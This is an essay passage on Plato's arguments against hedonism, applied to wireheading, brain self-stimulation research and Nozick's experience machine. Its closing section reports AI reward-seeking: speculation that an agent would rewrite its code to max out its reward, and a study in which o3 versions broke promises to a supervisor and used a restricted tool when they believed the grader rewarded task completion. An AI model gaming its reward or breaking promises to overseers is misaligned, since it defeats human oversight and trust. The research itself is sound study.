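The second argument (497e–499b) starts from the idea that good people are good because good things are present in them, just as beautiful people are beautiful because beauty is present in them. Callicles agrees, and also agrees that the good are the wise and brave, and the bad are fools and cowards.

Socrates then asks him about war. When the enemy withdraws, the cowards enjoy it about as much as the brave men do, and perhaps more. When the enemy advances, both groups are distressed, the cowards perhaps more. If pleasure is the good, its presence makes people good, so the coward is at least as good as the brave man whenever the enemy withdraws.

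The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it undeniable that good people are good because of the presence of good things. But a hedonist can deny this, because having good things is different from being a good person. Beauty makes its owner beautiful, but money, which Callicles would surely count as a good thing, makes its owner rich without making him brave or wise. If pleasure is good in the way money is, a coward who enjoys the enemy's retreat is briefly better off but still a coward.

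Callicles cannot easily use this defence. He has said that luxury, licence and liberty are both virtue and happiness, so he already treats being a good man and having a good life as the same thing. He also thinks the superior man, by which he means the brave and intelligent man, deserves more because he is superior. E. R. Dodds, whom Jenks quotes, observes that Callicles judges justice and self-control by the pleasure they bring, but really respects courage and practical wisdom.

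Callicles might say that courage is good only as a means to pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this implausible in a world of constant warfare, where a coward may well live longer. It also doesn't sound like him, since he admires brave men without calculating what they will gain from their bravery.

The argument therefore works against Callicles but not against every hedonist. Richard Parry, in *Psychological Dimensions of Elenchus in the Gorgias*, explains why refuting Callicles might matter to Socrates. He argues that beliefs about the best life express desires about how to live, so showing a man that his beliefs conflict also shows him that his desires do. This is how Socrates can claim to restrain Callicles' desires merely by refuting him.

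### Callicles' retreat, and the cook and the doctor

Callicles now changes his position and says that some pleasures are better than others, which he claims nobody doubts. He says he has been watching Socrates seize with childish delight on any concession, even one made in jest (499b). Socrates calls him a rascal. Jenks thinks Callicles is lying to save face, while Beversluis takes him at his word.

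Gerasimos Santas, Irwin and Kahn all point out that a hedonist could also call some pleasures worse than others, meaning that they lead to less pleasure, or more pain, in the long run. A night's drinking might then be a bad pleasure because of the hangover the next morning. Kahn adds that such cold calculation would hardly suit the hot-blooded Callicles.

Socrates interprets the concession differently, proposing that good pleasures are the beneficial ones, and that the beneficial pleasures of eating and drinking are those that produce health or strength. Callicles agrees. A careful hedonist would have replied that health is good because healthy people enjoy themselves more. Callicles instead accepts that people should do pleasant things for the sake of good things, and so gives up hedonism without hearing an argument against its more careful versions.

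Socrates next asks whether anyone can tell good pleasures from bad, or whether it takes an expert. Callicles says it takes an expert. Socrates then returns to the contrast between cookery and medicine that he had drawn for Polus and Gorgias. The cook aims at pleasure and works by routine, without studying what pleasure is or what causes it. The doctor has studied the patient's nature and can explain the treatment. Later (505a) Socrates adds that doctors let healthy people eat and drink as much as they like but hardly ever let the sick do so.

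Socrates says that the cook, unlike the doctor, has the wrong aim and lacks knowledge. But a cook might learn what causes pleasure and still care about nothing else. Socrates would then have to object to the cook's aim alone, and he does call it flattery when anyone serves pleasure without regard for better and worse. To show that this is a fault, however, he needs a good other than pleasure, so the contrast with the doctor illustrates his view more than it supports it.

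The contrast suggests asking, as a doctor would, what is causing the man's itch and whether scratching is good for his skin.

### Scratching in the *Philebus*

Plato returned to the itch in the *Philebus*, probably decades later, and treated it as a symptom of disease. Socrates borrows a method from some stern thinkers who say that so-called pleasures are only escapes from pain. He doesn't accept their conclusion, but he agrees that to understand pleasure we should study its most intense examples, just as we would study hardness by looking at the hardest things.

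Socrates argues that the most intense pleasures satisfy the most intense desires. People with a fever feel thirst more sharply than healthy people and get more pleasure from relieving it. So the greatest pleasures occur in sickness and in riotous living. In Harold North Fowler's 1925 translation, Socrates specifies that he means greater intensity, not a greater number of pleasures.

Socrates' example is relieving an itch by scratching. He asks whether the feeling is pleasure or pain, and his companion Protarchus calls it "a mixed evil". When the inflammation is deep and scratching reaches only the surface, there may be more pain than pleasure. When pleasure predominates, the slight pain that remains tickles the man and makes him mildly impatient, and an excess of pleasure can make him leap about and shout. Socrates then describes someone very like Callicles (47b). The more foolish and unrestrained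 this man is, the more he chases such pleasures, and he thinks the happiest person is the one who lives most entirely in them.

This gives even a hedonist a reason to question the second premise about the scratcher, that his life could contain enough pleasure. An intense pleasure may come with so much pain that a milder one would leave him better off. If scratching gives 9 units of pleasure and 6 of pain, the balance is 3, which is less than that of a pleasant smell that gives 4 units of pleasure and no pain. But Socrates accepts that pleasure sometimes outweighs the pain in these mixtures, so he cannot reject a life of scratching just because it contains pain.

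The sick man with a fever can recover and enjoy other things, but the scratcher has made his happiness depend on relieving an itch. He cannot get rid of the pain without losing the pleasure, so by his own standard, a doctor who cured him would have done him harm.

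## How far the images apply to wireheading

A person with a pleasure electrode is like the man who scratches because he can get pleasure by pressing a button, without wine or honey. Comparing him with the man whose jars leak requires knowing how often he presses, what he feels when he does, and what happens when he stops. Researchers have learned something about all three, mostly from experiments on rats.

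### The rats that stimulated themselves

James Olds and Peter Milner found the effect by accident. According to *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, Olds noticed that a rat kept returning to the place where it had received a pulse of current in its brain. The experimenters quickly built a device that let the rat trigger the pulse itself.

Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, then tested rats with electrodes in different parts of the brain. For three hours at a time, each press of a lever sent a current through the electrode, and for the next 30 minutes the lever did nothing. NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* explains the scoring: they divided the time into 30-second intervals and counted those in which the rat pressed at least once. SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical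 Stimulation* gives the results for all 15 rats, including these:

| Site of electrode | Rats | Intervals with a press, current on | Intervals with a press, current off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Septal area | 4 | 75–92% | 6–21% |
| Mammillothalamic tract | 1 | 71% | 9% |
| Cingulate | 2 | 36–37% | 9–10% |
| Hippocampus | 1 | 11% | 14% |
| Medial geniculate | 2 | 0% | 21–31% |

The rats in the last row pressed the lever only when it delivered no current, which suggests that they disliked the current. One or two rats per site is very little evidence, but the four septal rats behaved similarly. Olds and Milner called this reward's control over them "extreme, possibly exceeding that exercised by any other reward" used in earlier animal experiments.

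Macmillan's *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain* records that some of the later rats Olds described in 1956 pressed the lever as often as 5,000 times an hour, and that some went on for 24 hours without rest. *Dopamine and Beyond* adds that rats will choose the stimulation over food and water, and that a recent dose makes them work harder for the next. Stimulation therefore seems to increase the desire for more, as if each jugful poured into Plato's jar widened the hole.

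Socrates' man with rotten jars suffers extreme distress whenever he stops filling them, but the rats with septal electrodes pressed the lever rather little once it stopped delivering stimulation. This doesn't show that they were content, because lever-pressing is a poor measure of distress. Still, the experiment gives more support to the endless pouring in Socrates' image than to the distress.

### A patient who could not stop

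The misery is easier to see in a human case. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman who had an electrode in her right thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, to treat chronic pain. She found that the current also produced erotic sensations.

Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes the details. She ran the current continuously at 75% of its maximum and often added short bursts at full strength, which aroused her without bringing orgasm. At her worst she did this all day, neglecting her family and hygiene. She tampered with the device to strengthen the stimulation, and the finger she used on the dial developed a chronic ulcer. She kept using it despite several episodes of abnormally fast heartbeat. Over two years she developed frequent anxiety attacks, spells of compulsive water-drinking, and periods of almost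 complete inactivity.

The woman with the stimulator is much like the man who has to fill his jars day and night. At times she begged others to limit her access to it, but each time she soon demanded it back. Callicles calls self-control a kind of slavery, but this woman asked other people to control her because her own desire had become more enslaving than their control.

Portenoy and colleagues concluded that their case establishes a potential for addiction to deep brain stimulation. The case shows that a wirehead can live like the man with leaky jars. A single case can't show how many would, especially since doctors tend to write up unusual patients.

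### Wanting without liking

Olds at first assumed that his rats pressed the lever because the current felt good. Many neuroscientists now distinguish wanting, the drive to get a reward, from liking, the enjoyment of having it. *Endogenous opioids in the olfactory tubercle and their roles in olfaction* explains that researchers measure liking in animals by running sugar solution into their mouths and watching for movements such as rhythmic sticking out of the tongue. On the newer interpretation, pressing the lever shows that a rat wants the current, but not necessarily that it likes it.

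Drug studies in people support the same conclusion. L-DOPA, a medicine that produces surges of the brain chemical dopamine, does not raise ordinary people's ratings of pleasure, according to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*. The dopamine surges that amphetamine causes correlate poorly with how much people say they like the drug, but well with how much more of it they want. Liking seems to depend more on the brain's own opioids. In *Hedonic processing in humans is mediated by an opioidergic mechanism* (Buchel, Miedl and Sprenger, 2018), people got less pleasure from erotic pictures when the drug naloxone blocked their opioid receptors. Naloxone also reduced activity in reward areas of the brain when the reward arrived, but not while people were waiting for it.

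The blogger Yvain applied the distinction to wireheading in *Are wireheads happy?*. He suggests that someone who found a black-market brain surgeon might not end up happy at all, and would just very much want to keep the current on. *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, an early report of human self-stimulation, gives him some support, since its two patients stimulated some regions at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure.

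Such a user would be worse off than the man in Socrates' comparison. Callicles defended the leaky jars by saying that the pleasure is in the pouring, but this user pours all day and enjoys hardly any of it, even if the effort is tiny.

The distinction also matters for Callicles' ideal, in which people satisfy their desires and enjoy doing so (494c). A user who craves a pulse 5,000 times an hour and gets it every time satisfies 5,000 desires an hour, perhaps without any enjoyment. Callicles would have to say whether he cares about the satisfaction or the enjoyment, and most of his admirers would probably choose the enjoyment.

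Some electrodes may work differently. Portenoy's patient reported pleasure, so she seems to have both wanted and liked the stimulation, but wanted it out of proportion to how much she liked it. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* describes a similar pattern in addiction, in which wanting grows while liking may stay the same.

### A wire with no cost

Suppose surgeons learn to stimulate liking itself. Yvain quotes a suggestion that activating certain opioid receptors directly would bring "emotionally self-sufficient bliss". Even if the wire were cheap and painless, the pleasure never faded, and the user felt no distress when the current stopped, somebody else would have to feed him. Tomasik (2014) points out that a creature that never got bored with a single source of reward might exploit it until it died of exhaustion or dehydration.

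Most of what Socrates said about the man with leaky jars does not apply to this user. Nothing he wants is scarce, he doesn't toil, and distress doesn't drive him. If anything, he resembles the man with sound jars. Anyone who preferred that man because he was at ease should find the wire attractive.

Callicles can't object that a wireheading user lives like a stone, because the user feels pleasure all day and a stone feels none. Epicurus would see less value in the stimulation, since he thought that nothing could add to a contented person's pleasure.

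Plato's later dialogues offer one argument against wireheading. On van Zoonen's reading of the *Republic*, the user would only seem to be enjoying himself, because the current meets no need. But a hedonist who values the feeling can concede that the pleasure isn't "real" and still want the wire if it feels exactly as good as the best day of someone's life.

The remaining objection is that most people judge the scratcher's life to be a poor one, however pleasant it is. That judgement doesn't depend on effort or pain, so improving the wire doesn't answer it.

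### Why Nozick's machine is a different test

Philosophers usually discuss this kind of judgement through Robert Nozick's experience machine. *In Defense of Happiness* (Silverstein 2000) quotes Nozick's description of a machine that can give its user the experience of writing a great poem, bringing about world peace, or loving someone and being loved in return. Once inside, the user doesn't remember plugging in. Nozick thinks most people would refuse to plug in because we want to do things and not just experience doing them, to be a certain sort of person, and to have contact with a reality that people didn't make.

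Unlike the user of an experience machine, the scratcher is in contact with reality. His itch is real, he really scratches it, and he isn't deceived about anything, but he has nothing else in his life. The machine's user believes he has poems, friends and world peace. One can therefore find the machine perfectly acceptable and still pity the scratcher. The user of an electrode that produces only pleasure resembles the scratcher, because he may know exactly what is happening to him.

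In *Hedonism, the Experience Machine, and Virtual Reality*, Crisp calls the experience machine a distraction. He imagines an improved version in which many people share one virtual world, make choices and form friendships there, and climb a virtual Kilimanjaro that takes as much planning and skill as the real one. It is hard to say what these people are missing. Crisp thinks that if hedonism has a fault, it is that it leaves out values other than pleasantness, a point philosophers had been making without the machine for thousands of years. Socrates' question about the itch is an early example.

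Crisp's *Hedonism Reconsidered* (2006) blames hedonism's decline on two objections, the experience machine and the charge that hedonism is a "philosophy of swine" that reduces all value to one common denominator. Plato's itch-scratcher is a version of the second objection.

A machine that gives nothing but pleasure is a closer match. *The Universal pure pleasure machine: Suicide or nirvana?* (Inglis, 2021) discusses such a device. People may see using it as suicide if they focus on what the user has given up, or as nirvana if they imagine how he feels.

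### The mollusc and the oyster

Plato came close to the case of wireheading in the *Philebus* (21a–d). Socrates asks Protarchus whether he would accept a whole life of the greatest pleasures. Protarchus says yes, and that he would need nothing more. Socrates then asks him to imagine that life without thought, knowledge, memory or true opinion. Protarchus would not know whether he was enjoying himself, remember having enjoyed himself a moment ago, or be able to work out that he would enjoy himself later. Socrates says this is the life of a mollusc or some other shelled sea creature, not of a human being. Protarchus admits that the argument has left him speechless.

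O'Reilly thinks Socrates uses the mollusc to reduce to absurdity the idea that a life could be *most pleasant* without any thought, because pleasure requires some awareness of it. This is a more ambitious argument than saying that the mollusc has all the pleasure there is but lacks other good things. Her version of the argument would worry even a hedonist, who would have to restore the wire user's memory and foresight to maximise his pleasure.

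But a hedonist can accept the correction and still endorse wireheading, because a perfect electrode need not erase memory. Its user could know that he felt wonderful, remember yesterday's bliss and look forward to tomorrow's. If his life still seems poor, O'Reilly's version of the argument can't explain why, and Socrates needs the simpler claim that people want knowledge and memory for more than the pleasure they bring.

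Kraut (2017), in *Oysters and Experience Machines*, defends a similar claim while holding that well-being consists only of experiences. He thinks it is made up of many goods, and that pleasure is only one element of a good experience. Suppose you had been looking forward to hearing an orchestra with a unique sound, and somebody gave you the pleasure of the concert without the sound. You would be deeply disappointed, because the music is most of what makes the experience good.

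Kraut uses this view against an argument by the early twentieth-century philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart. McTaggart imagined an oyster-like creature with very little consciousness and slightly more pleasure than pain. He concluded that if it lived long enough, its life would be better than any human life, because its small daily gains would eventually add up to more than any fixed amount. Kraut replies that some goods belong to a higher order, and enough of them is better than any amount of lower goods, just as a student who writes many C papers never does better than one who writes fewer A papers. A life with only a single bland pleasure would be inferior even if the pleasure never faded.

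Kraut's argument bears directly on the unfading wire, but his oyster feels only mild pleasure, while the wire might give very intense pleasure. The orchestra case helps to address this difference, because more intense pleasure would not supply the missing music. Kraut holds that no quantity of the lower good can ever make up for the lack of the higher one, and that this needs no explanation because our experience of both kinds of good makes it self-evident, but someone who has felt nothing like the wire may reasonably hesitate to agree.

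Kraut's position also shows how different the two thought experiments are. He rejects a life of mere pleasure, but since he thinks well-being depends entirely on experience, he has no reason to rank a life in Nozick's machine below a real life that feels exactly the same.

### Can the hedonist explain the judgement away?

Silverstein offers one of the hedonists' two main replies, which is that Nozick moves too quickly from what we care about to what is good for us. When we say that something "matters", we may mean only that we want it, or that our lives go better for having it, and people can want things that do them no good. Our reluctance to swap places with the wire's user shows that we want something besides pleasure, but the hedonist can grant this and still deny that getting it would benefit us.

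The second reply is that our intuitions about such cases mislead us. Hewitt (2010) argues in *What do our intuitions about the experience machine really tell us* that telling readers to ignore practical worries isn't enough, because intuitions don't always respond to stipulation. A reader told that the wire never fails may still feel that it will. Hewitt adds that treating other things as ends in themselves may be the best way to get pleasure in the world as it is. If so, we would find the wire repellent even if hedonism were true, and our repulsion is weak evidence against it.

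This reply seems stronger against the wire than against most examples. The only compulsive users anyone has observed are people like Portenoy's patient, who had an ulcerated finger and attacks of anxiety. Thinking of such cases probably influences how people judge a perfect version of the wire.

This objection seems weaker against the scratcher. Everybody knows what scratching is like, and few people fear it, yet they wouldn't choose to spend their lives doing it. And a reason to distrust an intuition is not a reason to believe the opposite. Hedonists also rely on an intuition, that pleasure is good in itself, so they need to explain why we should trust that one and not the others.

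### Artificial agents

Vasilaki (2017), in *Is Epicurus the father of Reinforcement Learning?*, connects ancient hedonism with reinforcement learning, the method of training a system by rewarding what it does. Epicurus advised people to pass over pleasures that bring greater trouble later and to accept pains that lead to greater pleasures. Vasilaki writes this as a sum,

*R*ₜ = *r*ₜ₊₁ + *r*ₜ₊₂ + … + *r*_T

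where each *r* is the pleasure or pain at one later moment, up to a final moment *T*. This is what a reinforcement learner tries to maximise, except that learners usually also give less weight to rewards that are further off. Nothing in the sum records where a reward came from. Seventy years of scratching score the same as seventy years of friendship if the numbers are the same.

Vasilaki cites Plato's *Protagoras*, where Socrates weighs pleasures against later pains in a similar way. The *Gorgias* suggests a different comparison, in which a reward signal relates to what its designers want it to measure roughly as the pleasant relates to the good. The signal is useful because it often matches what it is meant to measure, but problems arise when the two differ and the agent follows the signal.

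Whether an agent would take control of its own reward signal depends on how it evaluates its plans, according to an argument that Tomasik calls speculative. An agent that cares only about the reward figure it will read afterwards has every reason to rewrite its code to keep that figure at its maximum. An agent that judges each plan by its present goals for the world has reason to refuse, because it can foresee that the change would make it stop pursuing those goals. Parents might likewise refuse the experience machine because nobody would be left to look after their children.

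A milder form of the problem has already appeared in language models. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run without safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents saying that the grader, which automatically scores the model's work, rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. They trained a second copy on documents saying the reverse. Each model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed for its task.

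*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* reports that a late version of the model broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The later version's honesty therefore depended much more on what it believed would score well, somewhat as the cook in the *Gorgias* serves whatever pleases.

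These models guessed what would earn a reward and acted on the guess, but they had not taken control of their reward signal the way a wirehead does. The experiment's findings would also hold if the models felt nothing when they succeeded. When the cleaning robot fakes its meter, the people who wanted a clean floor have reason to complain, whether or not the robot has a life that could go badly. Socrates, by contrast, was complaining on the scratcher's own behalf.
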